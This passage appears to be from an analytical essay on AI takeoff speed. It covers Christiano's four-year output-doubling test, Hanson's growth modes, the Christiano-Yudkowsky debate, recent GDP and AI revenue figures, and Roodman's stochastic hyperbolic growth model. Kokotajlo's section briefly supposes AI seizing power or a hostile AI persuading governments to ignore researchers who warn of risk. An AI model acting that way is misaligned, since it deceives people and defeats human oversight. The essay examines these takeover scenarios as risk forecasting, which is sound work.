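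The same reasoning applies to doublings of eight and two years, or of 4,000 and 1,000 years, because only the ratio of four matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) highlights a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote. Such growth also passes the test as long as each doubling takes at least a quarter as long as the one before.

Estimates of B from the historical record are well below 2. Kremer's simple model has B = 1, and Roodman later estimated about 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BCE. To see how easily these pass, use the fact that output on a hyperbola is proportional to (years left)^(−1/B). Output doubles over an interval of d years that ends with d/(2^B − 1) years left. The first one-year doubling therefore begins with 2^B/(2^B − 1) years left, and over the four years before that, output grows by a factor of

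[1 + 4(2^B − 1)/2^B]^(1/B)

This is 3 when B is 1 and 4.4 when B is 0.55. The first four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins when B is 1, and about five and a half years before when B is 0.55.

### The test on one of Hanson's jumps

The calculation below assumes that the economy jumps to a new growth mode with a doubling time of two weeks, which is in the middle of the range Hanson forecast in May 2000. It starts from the current doubling time of about 15 years, then repeats with the 6.3-year doubling time he fitted to industry.

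Christiano's prediction that output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year fails badly if output is simply the sum of the old growth mode and the new. A new mode that doubles every two weeks is about 70 million times smaller than the old one a year before it catches up. The first one-year doubling therefore begins when nobody could notice anything unusual, and output has grown by only 20 percent in the previous four years.

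Hanson's transition formula, with a power a of 0.094, makes the change more gradual. Let t be the time in years, with zero at the moment when the two modes are equal. Between t₁ and t₂, output is multiplied by

e^(g(t₂ − t₁)) × [(1 + e^(u·t₂)) / (1 + e^(u·t₁))]^(1/a)

Here g is the old mode's growth rate, and u is the difference between the two modes' rates multiplied by *a*. A doubling time of 15 years gives g = 0.046. The new mode's rate is 18.08, so u is 0.094 × 18.04, or 1.70. Setting the result to 2 for a one-year interval gives t₁ = −2.5, so the first one-year doubling begins two and a half years before the modes are equal. Output grows by 40 percent over the four years before that doubling begins. If the old mode's doubling time is 6.3 years instead of 15, output grows by 78 percent.

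| Growth path | Growth factor over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, B = 0.55 | 4.4 | passes |
| Hyperbola, B = 1 | 3.0 | passes |
| Hyperbola, B = 2 | 2.0 | just passes |
| Two-week mode, power 0.094, from a 6.3-year doubling time | 1.8 | narrowly fails |
| Two-week mode, power 0.094, from a 15-year doubling time | 1.4 | fails |
| Two-week mode, plain sum, from a 15-year doubling time | 1.2 | fails |

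The close cases depend on using the power of 0.094 from the shift between farming and industry. Hanson's power for the shift from hunting to farming was 2.4, which would make the next jump even more abrupt than a plain sum would. With a power of 0.094, output passes the test only if the new mode's doubling time is longer than about four weeks, or just under three weeks if growth starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years. Hanson's entire May 2000 range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks fails, while a doubling time of a month, the slow end of his 2008 forecast, passes.

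Of the two older descriptions of history, a smooth hyperbola therefore passes the four-year doubling test easily, while a Hanson-style jump fails or comes close to failing. This fits poorly with Christiano's description of Hanson as a central example of someone who expected a slow takeoff. Christiano and Hanson agreed that AI would spread through the whole economy, but the test measures how abruptly output changes, and a widespread change can also be abrupt.

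The hyperbola is also reassuring only if world output as a whole follows it, which it stopped doing decades ago. Suppose that only a small AI-run sector, making up 1 percent of the economy, follows the curve, that its next doubling will take a year, and that B is 1. The sector needs almost seven doublings to match the rest of the economy. They all fit into the next two years, and the last takes about a week. World output would fail the test even though the sector had grown smoothly. Christiano's claim that AI will overtake people when it is only about as fast as they are would rule this case out, so his argument depends more on that claim than on the historical fit.

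### Chimpanzees and humans

Christiano considered human evolution the best argument for a fast takeoff. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, though ours are larger, and their lineages separated only a few million years ago. Yet humans have built cities and nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees have had almost no effect on the world. If AI went through a similar change, a system just short of that change would be nearly useless, contradicting the premise that a slightly worse AI has nearly as much impact.

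*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* applies the analogy to the timeline of AI research, while warning that the comparison is forced. Humans evolved from a chimpanzee-like ancestor in about seven million of the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of the history of AI research since 1955 is about a year. An AI as able as a chimpanzee could hardly double world output, so a one-year step from there to human ability would leave no time for a four-year doubling. The essay adds that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, with no comparable result.

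Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities in question. A chimpanzee's evolutionary success is measured by how many offspring it leaves, which depends little on designing tools, doing science or passing on knowledge. Knowledge that builds up over generations is very useful to a group, but the individual who passes it on may gain almost nothing, and natural selection doesn't favor a trait for its future benefits. So simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at technology without being favored by selection. In Christiano's view, the trait that evolution selects for changes gradually, but other traits can change very quickly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to improve gradually.

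*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years but forgets to hire anyone to sell them. When it opens a sales department, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions. Such a jump could not happen at a company that had cared about profit all along.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He wrote that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be generally useful, so the path should look at least somewhat different when engineers aim for general ability. But he thought the example still shows something about which minds are possible. Natural selection adds a few genes at a time. If a few changes to an ape brain made chemistry, metallurgy and spaceflight possible all at once, then some designs gain a very wide range of abilities from a small modification. Such a design is no harder for AI developers to come across just because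 evolution was not selecting for it.

People still disagree about whether the jump happened because evolution had not been selecting for the abilities involved or because of the nature of those abilities. Passing on skills could produce the second kind of jump. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it lasts for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred. So as copying steadily improves, the amount of knowledge a group can keep grows much faster, even if a designer has been working towards that goal from the start.

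Christiano's reply greatly weakens the inference from apes to AI, because it gives an ordinary explanation for a jump that would otherwise suggest that intelligence is unlike other technologies. To establish that AI will improve smoothly, he still needs evidence from technologies that people were trying hard to improve.

### Most of the technology and little of the impact

Yudkowsky's broader objection was that the essay kept returning to the intuition that an earlier design with 95 percent of the technology should have at least 10 percent of the impact, which he saw no reason to believe. No company with 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go,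 added little new technology to what already existed, yet it broke the trend in playing strength.

He gave three ways in which gradual improvements in design can have sudden effects. Having nineteen out of twenty key insights may yield much less than 95 percent of the ability. Greater ability may have little effect until it crosses some threshold in the outside world. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes no difference because approval takes years. And an AI that can improve itself may pass through intermediate stages very quickly.

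Christiano answered that his claim was about what earlier systems could do, and that he had no strong view about systems with 90 percent of the technology. He argued that if some AI could set off runaway self-improvement in a day, an AI that existed years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have taken off first. He also expected jumps like AlphaGo's mainly in fields where little money had been spent, as when a large laboratory takes over from individual programmers. He thought that by the time AI could transform the economy, the industry would have invested trillions of dollars and tried most of the easy improvements.

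The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weaker evidence about growth than they look, because one competitor can end up far larger than anything similar before it without total output jumping. World output is the sum of thousands of products, so most individual surprises average out. The threshold argument is harder to answer because it could apply to many uses of AI at once. It also shows that the premise about impact is an assumption about both AI and the world it enters.

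Yudkowsky wanted a concrete example of an AI that could double the world economy in four years without soon leading to one that could end the world. In their conversation, Christiano pointed to factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which uses Christiano's definition of slow takeoff, offers a toy model of such growth. Automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built factories, but only three-quarters do at any time, so the stock doubles about every two and a half years. The paper puts industry at about a quarter of world output. If all industry grew at that pace while everything else grew by 3 percent a year, world output would double over the four years from year four to year eight. It could not double within a single year, because even its fastest-growing part takes two and a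 half years to double.

That provides the requested picture of the intermediate stage but leaves open Yudkowsky's other concern, that someone might develop a far more general AI during those eight years. The factories would then have started a four-year doubling that had no time to finish.

### Historical precedents and Christiano's odds

Christiano thought his basic argument had a very good track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy rather than to the chain reaction. This makes nuclear weapons a poorer precedent for runaway self-improvement than Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile suggests. They remain a good precedent for finding a resource far richer than anything in use,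 which is close to what Yudkowsky thinks happened when evolution produced the human brain.

Christiano chose the ratio of four so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than any plausible precedent. AI Impacts later found apparent exceptions in the history of world output, which date from around the spread of farming.

Christiano conceded that a break with the fourfold rule would not look so strange, though he was sceptical of the ancient figures and suspected that later revisions would smooth out the accelerations. He wrote that a fast takeoff by his definition would probably resemble the agricultural revolution sped up ten-thousandfold. The record contains only two large accelerations, and the data are poor for the one that seems to break the rule, so history only modestly supports expecting the next one to follow the rule.

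Christiano's confidence was also moderate. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In an online exchange, he gave around a 30 percent chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a one-year doubling of output with no complete four-year doubling before it. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme world Yudkowsky imagined, and similar odds to several other outcomes, including one in which growth never takes off and one in which a single dominant power halts it before output can double in four years.

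## Whether AI shows up in output before it transforms the world

Christiano's four-year doubling test measures AI by its effect on world output. It assumes that people will use powerful AI widely, and early enough to affect the economy, before anyone builds AI that could take over. Several writers who share his concern about AI risk doubt one or both parts of that assumption.

### Losing control before growth rises

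In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that economic growth is a poor way to date or measure a takeoff. He thought the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from what AI can do, but they might depend on different abilities, and each would follow after its own delay. Unless the abilities are closely linked and the delays similar, either event could come years before the other.

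Kokotajlo sketched several ways in which the point of no return could come before AI sped up the whole economy. To have that economic effect, AI would have to do many jobs more cheaply than people, but a political faction could afford a single brilliant adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run. Companies also need time to design products, test them and build factories, while a seizure of power can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers. Rival states might also keep their best systems off the market.

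Kokotajlo's historical example was European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output had not visibly sped up. Christiano answered that Kokotajlo should look at Europe rather than the world. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was unusually high for its time. If world population had grown that fast from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are nearer fiftyfold. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. It still suggests that the region where growth starts can gain power over the others before world output rises much.

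Christiano also told Kokotajlo that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier technologies did, so companies could deploy one generation widely in the months or years before a much better one arrived. That shortens one of Kokotajlo's two delays, but it could still be the longer one. I take Kokotajlo's argument mainly as a warning against waiting for growth statistics before acting. It gives no particular reason to think the point of no return will come first, and he didn't claim to be confident that it would.

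### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky was more definite. He expected output to stay on trend until the world ended. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he blamed law and bureaucracy for most of the delay in AI's economic effects. He argued that governments that wanted to double output could already open their borders and let people build houses. Since they do neither, he expected them to stop AIs from building houses too. He also expected flawless machine translation to leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. He said the company that ended the world might well have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

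Regulation is thus one of the thresholds Yudkowsky had in mind, since it holds back every AI except one powerful enough to ignore it.

Christiano accepted that some countries might refuse to build, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also didn't think that adoption had to involve many firms. Google already made up about 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 percent. His original essay had also argued that since current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time.

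The slow end of that range can be very slow. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required firms to reorganise at great cost, and may have lowered output at first. Christiano's intermediate stage is easier to picture for software, which spreads over existing networks, than for housing or medicine, where the delay comes from permits and trials that a somewhat better AI does not shorten. He conceded that regulation could prove him wrong in one way. He thought a fast takeoff very likely if people refused for a long time to let AI speed up AI research and then changed their minds.

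### When only some goods become cheap

Even if people use AI widely, GDP may not rise in step with what AI can do. Statisticians combine haircuts and computer programs into one total by weighting each quantity by its price, and when prices change a lot, the total depends on which prices they use. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean*, a 2021 essay, argues that real GDP therefore mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least.

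Suppose people spend $50 on tasks that AI can do and $50 on everything else. AI then makes its tasks a hundred times cheaper, and people buy a hundred times as many, so they still spend $50 on those tasks and $50 on everything else. At the old prices, output has risen from $100 to $5,050, or about fiftyfold. At the new prices, it has risen from $50.50 to $100, slightly less than double, and by this measure it could never more than double, however cheap the tasks became.

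A reader of the essay pointed out that American statisticians introduced chain-weighting partly to deal with this problem, after computer prices fell steeply. Under chain-weighting, they update the prices every year and multiply the yearly growth figures together. If the change in the example happens gradually, chained output rises tenfold.

This solves the problem of choosing a base year, but the result still depends heavily on how much more people buy as the price falls. If the hundredfold fall in price leads them to buy only twice as many of the tasks, chained output rises by 13 percent. If the price falls 10,000-fold and they buy four times as many, output again rises by 13 percent. GDP isn't exactly wrong here, since people have little use for more of something already nearly free. But what an AI can do could differ enormously between the two cases, including in work that nobody sells.

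### A smooth rise that just misses the test

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, makes the simpler objection that AI's share of the economy could grow smoothly and still be too small to notice until shortly before it takes over.

In a comment on the post, Christiano answered with an example. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output *h* plus AI output *a*, and AI output triples every year. Total output doubles within a year when the increase equals the starting total. Tripling adds 2*a*, so the first one-year doubling begins when 2*a* = *h* + *a*, or *a* = *h*. The table holds human output at 100.

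| Years from the start of the first one-year doubling | AI output | Total output | Growth over the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 2.4% |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 7.1% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 20% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | |

Over the four years before the one-year doubling begins, total output grows by a factor of 200/101.2, or 1.976. The test requires a factor of 2, so this path narrowly fails, even though AI output grew at a steady rate, tripling every year. Christiano added that human output would be growing too. If it grows by 3 percent a year, the factor is 2.19 and the path passes.

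If human output grows by 3 percent a year, the line between passing and failing falls where AI output grows about 3.2-fold a year. Someone living through these years would hardly notice which side of the line the economy was on, because in the table growth goes from below 3 percent to 100 percent in four years either way.

By the time of this comment, Christiano had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, and he thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. But he put nearly all of his fast-takeoff probability on paths close to the line between slow and fast. He gave less than 10 percent to a leap from almost no effect on output.

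He expected real economies to be slower than the example. AI and people are partly complements, each making the other more productive, so output rises earlier than simple addition implies. One such effect is that AI would handle short tasks well before long ones, and he put perhaps a 30 percent chance on this alone making takeoff clearly slow. Doubling research labour also doesn't double the results if computers and experiments lag behind, and investors can't multiply their spending indefinitely. But AI labour might concentrate on AI research, where few people work. If half of it went there, AI could begin to speed up its own progress when it matched the output of millions of people rather than billions.

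Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow can depend on how output is valued. An hour of AI research might be worth no more than an hour of any other skilled thought, or it might be worth vastly more because of what it leads to. Christiano thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely if imagined "alien accountants" valued everything on Earth by its future benefits, but he acknowledged that some reasonable measures would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one.

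Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to measure progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robots. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the thinking behind them. On the fast view, these technologies hardly improve while AI improves itself through software, and then advance by centuries within months. On the slow view, AI needs automated factories and laboratories to keep improving itself, so people would see physical signs earlier. Cotra also considers world output important, but says it brings complications that her argument doesn't need. Her measure avoids price indexes but still requires a judgment about what counts as a year's progress in, for example, batteries.

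### Growth and investment in 2025 and 2026

World growth shows no sign of a takeoff so far. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5 percent in 2025 and forecasts 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. At those rates, world output would grow by about 10 percent in total over the three years. To double in four years, it would have to grow 19 percent every year.

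Growth would have been lower without AI. Lawder (2026) reports in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* that the IMF expects strong AI investment to offset the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. But both sides of the debate expected ordinary growth at this stage. Yudkowsky predicted it until the very end, and Christiano's example has AI adding little until about four years before output doubles in a single year.

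The American figures look more dramatic. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, after 2.2 percent in the second. The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to consumer spending and business investment, including the AI build-out and software.

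Single quarters are a poor guide, though, since the same series shows 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives the average since 1947 as 3.1 percent. The IMF expects 2.3 percent for 2026 as a whole, so the American economy is on course for below-average growth during an AI boom.

The boom is much easier to see in investment. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports from the first estimate that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and spending on information processing equipment at 37.4 percent, while housing investment fell. Much of this equipment comes from abroad. A $100 chip made in Taiwan adds $100 to American investment, but statisticians subtract $100 for the import, so buying it leaves American GDP unchanged. Econbrowser therefore calls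 AI's net contribution "more modest". World GDP includes the chip's full value because the world as a whole has no imports to subtract.

All of this is spending on building AI, and there is little evidence so far about what people produce with it. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a China Securities Journal article on the IMF's forecast, reports the IMF's summary of the research, which is that AI can make particular tasks much more efficient but has had a limited effect on economy-wide data so far. The IMF also modelled a case in which AI investment brings larger and earlier productivity gains. In that case, world GDP is 0.6 percent above the baseline in 2029. The economist William Nordhaus's tests for early signs of acceleration also look beyond headline growth.

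Investment in AI somewhat supports Christiano's view. In 2021 he predicted that spending on AI would rise rapidly and that companies would bid up the prices of what they needed to build more computers. Yudkowsky replied that investment would rise quickly mainly if AI could make huge profits that bureaucrats were unable to block. The IMF now describes nearly what Christiano predicted, with data centres, chips and power plants increasing demand for land, energy and skilled labour before AI has raised productivity broadly.

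The weak productivity record fits Yudkowsky's view of slow adoption. It also fits the history of dynamos and computers, which raised productivity only after a delay, so we can infer little from it about whether AI's delay will last.

### Revenue of AI companies

AI revenue is a better early measure than economic growth, because it is visible while AI is still a tiny part of the economy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, Fortune, November 2026). OpenAI had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026). If we multiply Anthropic's quarterly revenue by four, the two companies' combined revenue is about $118 billion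 a year.

World output at current prices is somewhat above $100 trillion, so this revenue is about 0.1 percent of it. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Google, the Chinese developers and everyone else, and because part of the revenue pays for chips and electricity that other companies produce. It may also understate what users gain, since competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value of its product, as Yudkowsky noted in 2021.

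In Christiano's example, AI output that starts at 0.1 percent of human output and triples yearly adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year. It reaches the top row of the table in a little over two years and matches human output in about six. An economy on a path close to his dividing line would therefore have looked quite normal in 2026, so the absence of faster growth is almost no evidence against such a path.

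Christiano has also suggested a way to treat AI revenue as evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks annual AI revenue beforehand will peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with the peak equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps. Reaching $100 billion rules out the first four steps, so this person gave revenue a one-in-three chance of getting that far. A slow takeoff requires revenue to get that far, so reaching $100 billion should triple the odds of a slow takeoff relative to a fast one.

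A critic replied that a belief about how AI will make its final leap implies nothing about sales of earlier products. I think this is half right. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to believe that earlier AI won't transform the economy, but they needn't consider all smaller effects equally likely, and Yudkowsky didn't. He said in 2021 that he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years, but that revenues in the trillions were "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Christiano expected trillions. Revenue has reached $118 billion sooner than Yudkowsky's ten years, which counts a little against his emphasis on regulation, but both men allowed for that amount.

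Recent revenue growth fits Christiano's view less well. He guessed in 2021 that sales of OpenAI's coding assistant Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually. Anthropic's total revenue, which covers far more than coding, grew twelvefold in a year. Its quarterly growth has since slowed from about 144 to 47 percent, but that is still nearly fivefold a year, well above the dividing line of 3.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, barely changed over two months. Christiano's test would fail if AI output kept growing at Anthropic's recent pace until it rivalled human output, but it would pass if growth settled nearer to doubling or tripling each year, as he expected once investment became harder to expand.

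Timing also affects how fast output must grow to complete a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano thought transformative AI would most likely arrive in the 2030s, which left time for weaker systems to spread. On the IMF's figures, if the one-year doubling began at the start of 2029, output would have to grow by 81 percent during 2028 to complete the four-year doubling first. If it began at the start of 2031, growth of about 25 percent a year from 2028 to 2030 would be enough.

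## Roodman's 2020 model of hyperbolic growth with random shocks

A smooth hyperbola easily passes Christiano's four-year doubling test, so it matters how well a hyperbola describes past growth. In June 2020 David Roodman, a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, set out to measure this by modeling gross world product since 10,000 BCE as a hyperbolic growth process repeatedly disturbed by random shocks. In the fitted model, output has an even chance of becoming infinite by 2047. Roodman did not take that result literally, and much of his work discusses how to interpret it.

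### How one century's shocks carry into the next

Most earlier authors fitted a curve and ignored how a shock in one century affects the next. Even Kremer, whose statistics Roodman rated highest, treated each period's error as independent. Roodman objected that this is inconsistent with the theory, because if growth depends on the size of the economy, a shock that changes output also changes growth in every later year. With a scale exponent of 0.55, a plague that halves output lowers the growth rate by about a third. Positive shocks compound in the same way, which makes very early take-offs more likely than a bell curve would imply.

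Roodman therefore regarded history as one path among many that the same process could have produced. On another path, the wheel arrives a thousand years early. He borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to value stock options, and wrote

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is world output in billions of 1990 dollars, and dY is its change over a very short time dt. The term with s and B produces hyperbolic growth, as people reinvest output in whatever makes them productive. The term with δ is a constant rate of decay, as when tools wear out or skills are lost when people die. The last term adds the shocks, where each dW is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero and σ sets how strongly it moves output.

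Roodman chose the form of the last term for convenience. Substituting X = Y^(−B) turns the equation into one that the mathematician William Feller solved in 1951. Output becomes infinite when X reaches zero, and an exact formula gives the chance of that happening by any given date. But B then governs the size of the shocks as well as the trend, and Roodman warned that the model's estimate of how random history has been might be wrong as a result.

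Roodman tested his method on artificial histories generated with a known exponent, B, of 0.552. Estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. The test favours Roodman's method because the histories came from his own model, but it shows that Kremer's method can be much less precise.

### Infinity by 2047

Roodman's preferred fit uses 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019, spaced ten years apart after 1950. It estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The growth rate has therefore risen by about 46 percent with each doubling of output. A purely exponential version of the model fits far worse.

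Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's model gives a median explosion year of 2047. He gives that median a 95 percent margin of 16 years either way to reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters. The shocks also make the date uncertain, so even with every parameter at its best estimate, nine in ten explosions in the model fall between about 2039 and 2059.

Roodman also simulated 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE and found that actual output stayed mostly between the simulations' 40th and 60th percentiles. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Roodman had fitted the model to the same data and the simulated histories differ enormously. In a smaller batch of twenty, one exploded by 3000 BCE and others still hadn't by 5000 CE.

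In Roodman's model, the chance that output never explodes, starting from 2019, is about 10^−69. A simulated economy avoids explosion only if shocks shrink it until decay outweighs reinvestment, which happens when output is below about $69 million a year, enough to keep some 170,000 people at subsistence. The simulations start from $73.6 trillion, so 10^−69 is in effect the chance that the world economy shrinks roughly a millionfold. The equation has no term for people choosing smaller families, running out of useful ideas or meeting a physical limit, so the estimate doesn't measure how likely those are to stop the acceleration. Even within the model, the standard error is about fifty times the estimate.

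The 2047 date also depends on the model's estimate of current growth. In the model, average growth depends only on the level of output, and at the 2019 level the fitted equation gives about 7 percent a year, twice the actual rate. Davidson, who worked with Roodman's model before writing his own report, examined the consequences in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. The original model's median date for growth of 30 percent a year is 2043. When he set 2020 growth to 3.5 percent, roughly the recent world average, the date moved to about 2075. When he used 2 percent, the recent rate in frontier economies, it moved to 2110 or later. The delay is so long because the growth rate doubles most slowly at first, and the original model skips those early doublings. Davidson thought his adjustments might overcorrect if recent decades were unusually slow, but he still trusted the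 adjusted versions more.

### Where history departs from the model

A harder test fits the model only to data up to some date and checks how well it predicts the next observation. When the model is fitted to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman puts the p-value at about 0.1, which matches a two-sided test with 5 percent in each tail.

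One such result among the fourteen dates Roodman tested would not be surprising, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile of predictions, even though the model had by then been fitted to some of the industrial era's growth. The observations since 1990 are all at low percentiles. In the fit to the whole series, the percentiles fall at every step from 1960 on, because growth did not speed up as the fitted curve predicted.

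If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order. They pass a formal test for even spread, though with only 35 observations such a test can easily miss unevenness, and they fail the test for order (p = 0.007). Roodman had hoped to learn whether the industrial revolution could be explained as noise around a smooth acceleration, and he concluded that within his model it could not.

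Modern growth has been much steadier than the model predicts, as well as slower. At the 2019 level of output, the shocks in the fitted equation typically move a single year's growth about 10 percentage points from its average. In Roodman's data, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 percent.

### Different data, different dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the output series.

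| Data | B | Median explosion year | Chance of no explosion after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 × 10^−70 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 5 × 10^−139 |

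The exponent is well above zero in every row, so the broad finding of acceleration is robust. The explosion year varies by about three decades. The chance of no explosion varies by a factor of more than 10^100, which is another reason not to quote it as a real-world probability.

Roodman only mildly preferred the first row. Annual figures mix in short-term booms and recoveries, which can bias the long-run exponent downwards. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids assuming that growth worked the same way before people had language. Fitted to the million-year series with annual data after 1950, the model gives early humans a 98 percent chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories escaped decay. Roodman suggested that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only lucky histories contain people who can study them. His other explanation was that the model is substantially incomplete,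 which he said it "surely" is.

Errors in the ancient figures matter less than one might expect. Roodman scaled every observation down in line with its error margin, which cut the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63 percent and barely changed the modern ones. This lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median explosion date to 2050. Scaling the figures up instead gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043.

Roodman also tried De Long's output series, which ends in 2000, and got a median explosion date of 2022, which has now passed. His own series, cut off at 2000 for a fair comparison, gave 2031. More tellingly, adding the data from 2000 to 2019 to his own series moved its median 16 years later, to 2047.

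For world population, the exponent is 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate, and the median explosion comes in 2175. The model does much worse on income per person, where the estimated exponents are 1.70 for the world and 0.95 for France. Roodman used France to represent the economic frontier because it has unusually long records and was near the frontier in both Roman and modern times. Income per person barely moved for millennia and then rose rapidly, a pattern that an equation with one variable cannot easily produce. In both fits, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE.

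### Why steady growth is harder to explain

A fitted curve can predict the future poorly when no theory explains its shape. Roodman addressed this problem by arguing that standard growth theory produces hyperbolic growth once technology responds to output.

Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, every unit of output adds one unit to each input. After the first generation, there are two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. In the next generation, each input gains four units and reaches six, so output is 6 × 6, or 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each time.

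Robert Solow's influential growth model of the 1950s produces steady growth because it assumes that technology and labour grow at fixed rates, whatever the economy produces. Those two inputs hold everything else to a constant pace. Roodman shows that when every input both affects output and responds to it, steady growth requires the parameters to have exactly the right values. Otherwise, the economy tends to explode or decay.

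This is true even if ideas get harder to find. In his illustrative economy, explosion remains possible unless each doubling of technology cuts the progress from a given amount of spending by a factor of more than 500. A pessimistic reading of recent American data suggests a factor of about eight. But he assumes in this example that population responds to output, as it did before the demographic transition. Without that assumption, steady growth is possible under a much wider range of conditions.

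The illustrative economy also shows how sensitive such a system can be to its starting conditions. Roodman ran it twice from a Stone Age starting point, with plenty of people and little of anything else, but made the initial stocks of technology, capital and skills 0.3 percent smaller in the second run. The first economy barely changed for a long time and then grew explosively around 1800, while the second never escaped poverty.

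### A resource that can run out

Roodman then gave the economy a stock of natural resources that renews itself by 0.1 percent a year and shrinks as output uses it up. The slow renewal brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the booming economy then drains the stock, and output falls to zero almost at once.

The simulation is a poor forecast of environmental collapse because nobody in it notices the shortage and changes course, and Roodman hoped it was unrealistic. He included it to answer people who would reject accelerating-growth models merely because they end in infinity. Adding one neglected fact about the world removes the infinity but keeps the acceleration. Adding delays has a similar effect. Inventions spread instantly in the equation but take time to spread in reality, and with that delay included, output would stay finite but could still become enormous.

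### The outside view and its weight

Roodman called his projection an outside view, in the sense Hanson had used in 2008. He contrasted it with the inside view that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, as population growth slows and poor countries finish catching up. He hoped the conflict between the two would make people re-examine both, rather than accept the outside view outright.

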